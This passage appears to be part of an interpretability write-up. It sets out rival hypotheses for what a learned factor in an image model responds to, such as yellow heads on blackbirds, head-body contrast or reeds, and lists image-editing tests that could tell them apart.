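| The factor reacts to painted heads | Every edit to a head used paint | Repaint the head in its original yellow | Activation falls anyway |
| It responds to yellow anywhere on a bird | The bodies had no yellow to remove | Paint the body yellow on a bird with a black head | Activation rises |
| It responds to a pale head on a dark body | Black paint removed the contrast as well as the colour | Paint the head pale grey, as bright as the yellow | Activation stays high |
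| It responds to one species | The head is the best clue to a yellow-headed blackbird | Use photographs of verdins, small grey birds with yellow heads | Activation is low |
| It has a second meaning, such as reeds | 32 wrong answers and 30% of the activation remain unexplained | Find active photographs without yellow heads, and remove the reeds | Activation falls |

The test that repaints the object in yellow should be run first. If the activation falls even though the colour stays the same, the factor is sensitive to the paint itself, and the 70% drop can't be attributed to the change in colour alone. The other paint tests would then need a more realistic editing method.

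Several rival hypotheses could be partly right. For example, if pale grey heads keep half the original activation, both colour and contrast probably matter, and painting the body pale as well would help to separate the two effects. The 32 wrong answers are also worth sorting by hand. If most involve yellow flowers or yellow breasts, "yellow head" is too narrow, and if they involve orange heads, the factor may respond to a wider range of colours.

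If the factor keeps nearly all of its activation on the grey heads and the other rival hypotheses fail, the hypothesis becomes "pale head on a dark body". Testing its new predictions, for instance about bald eagles, requires a new set of image pairs.
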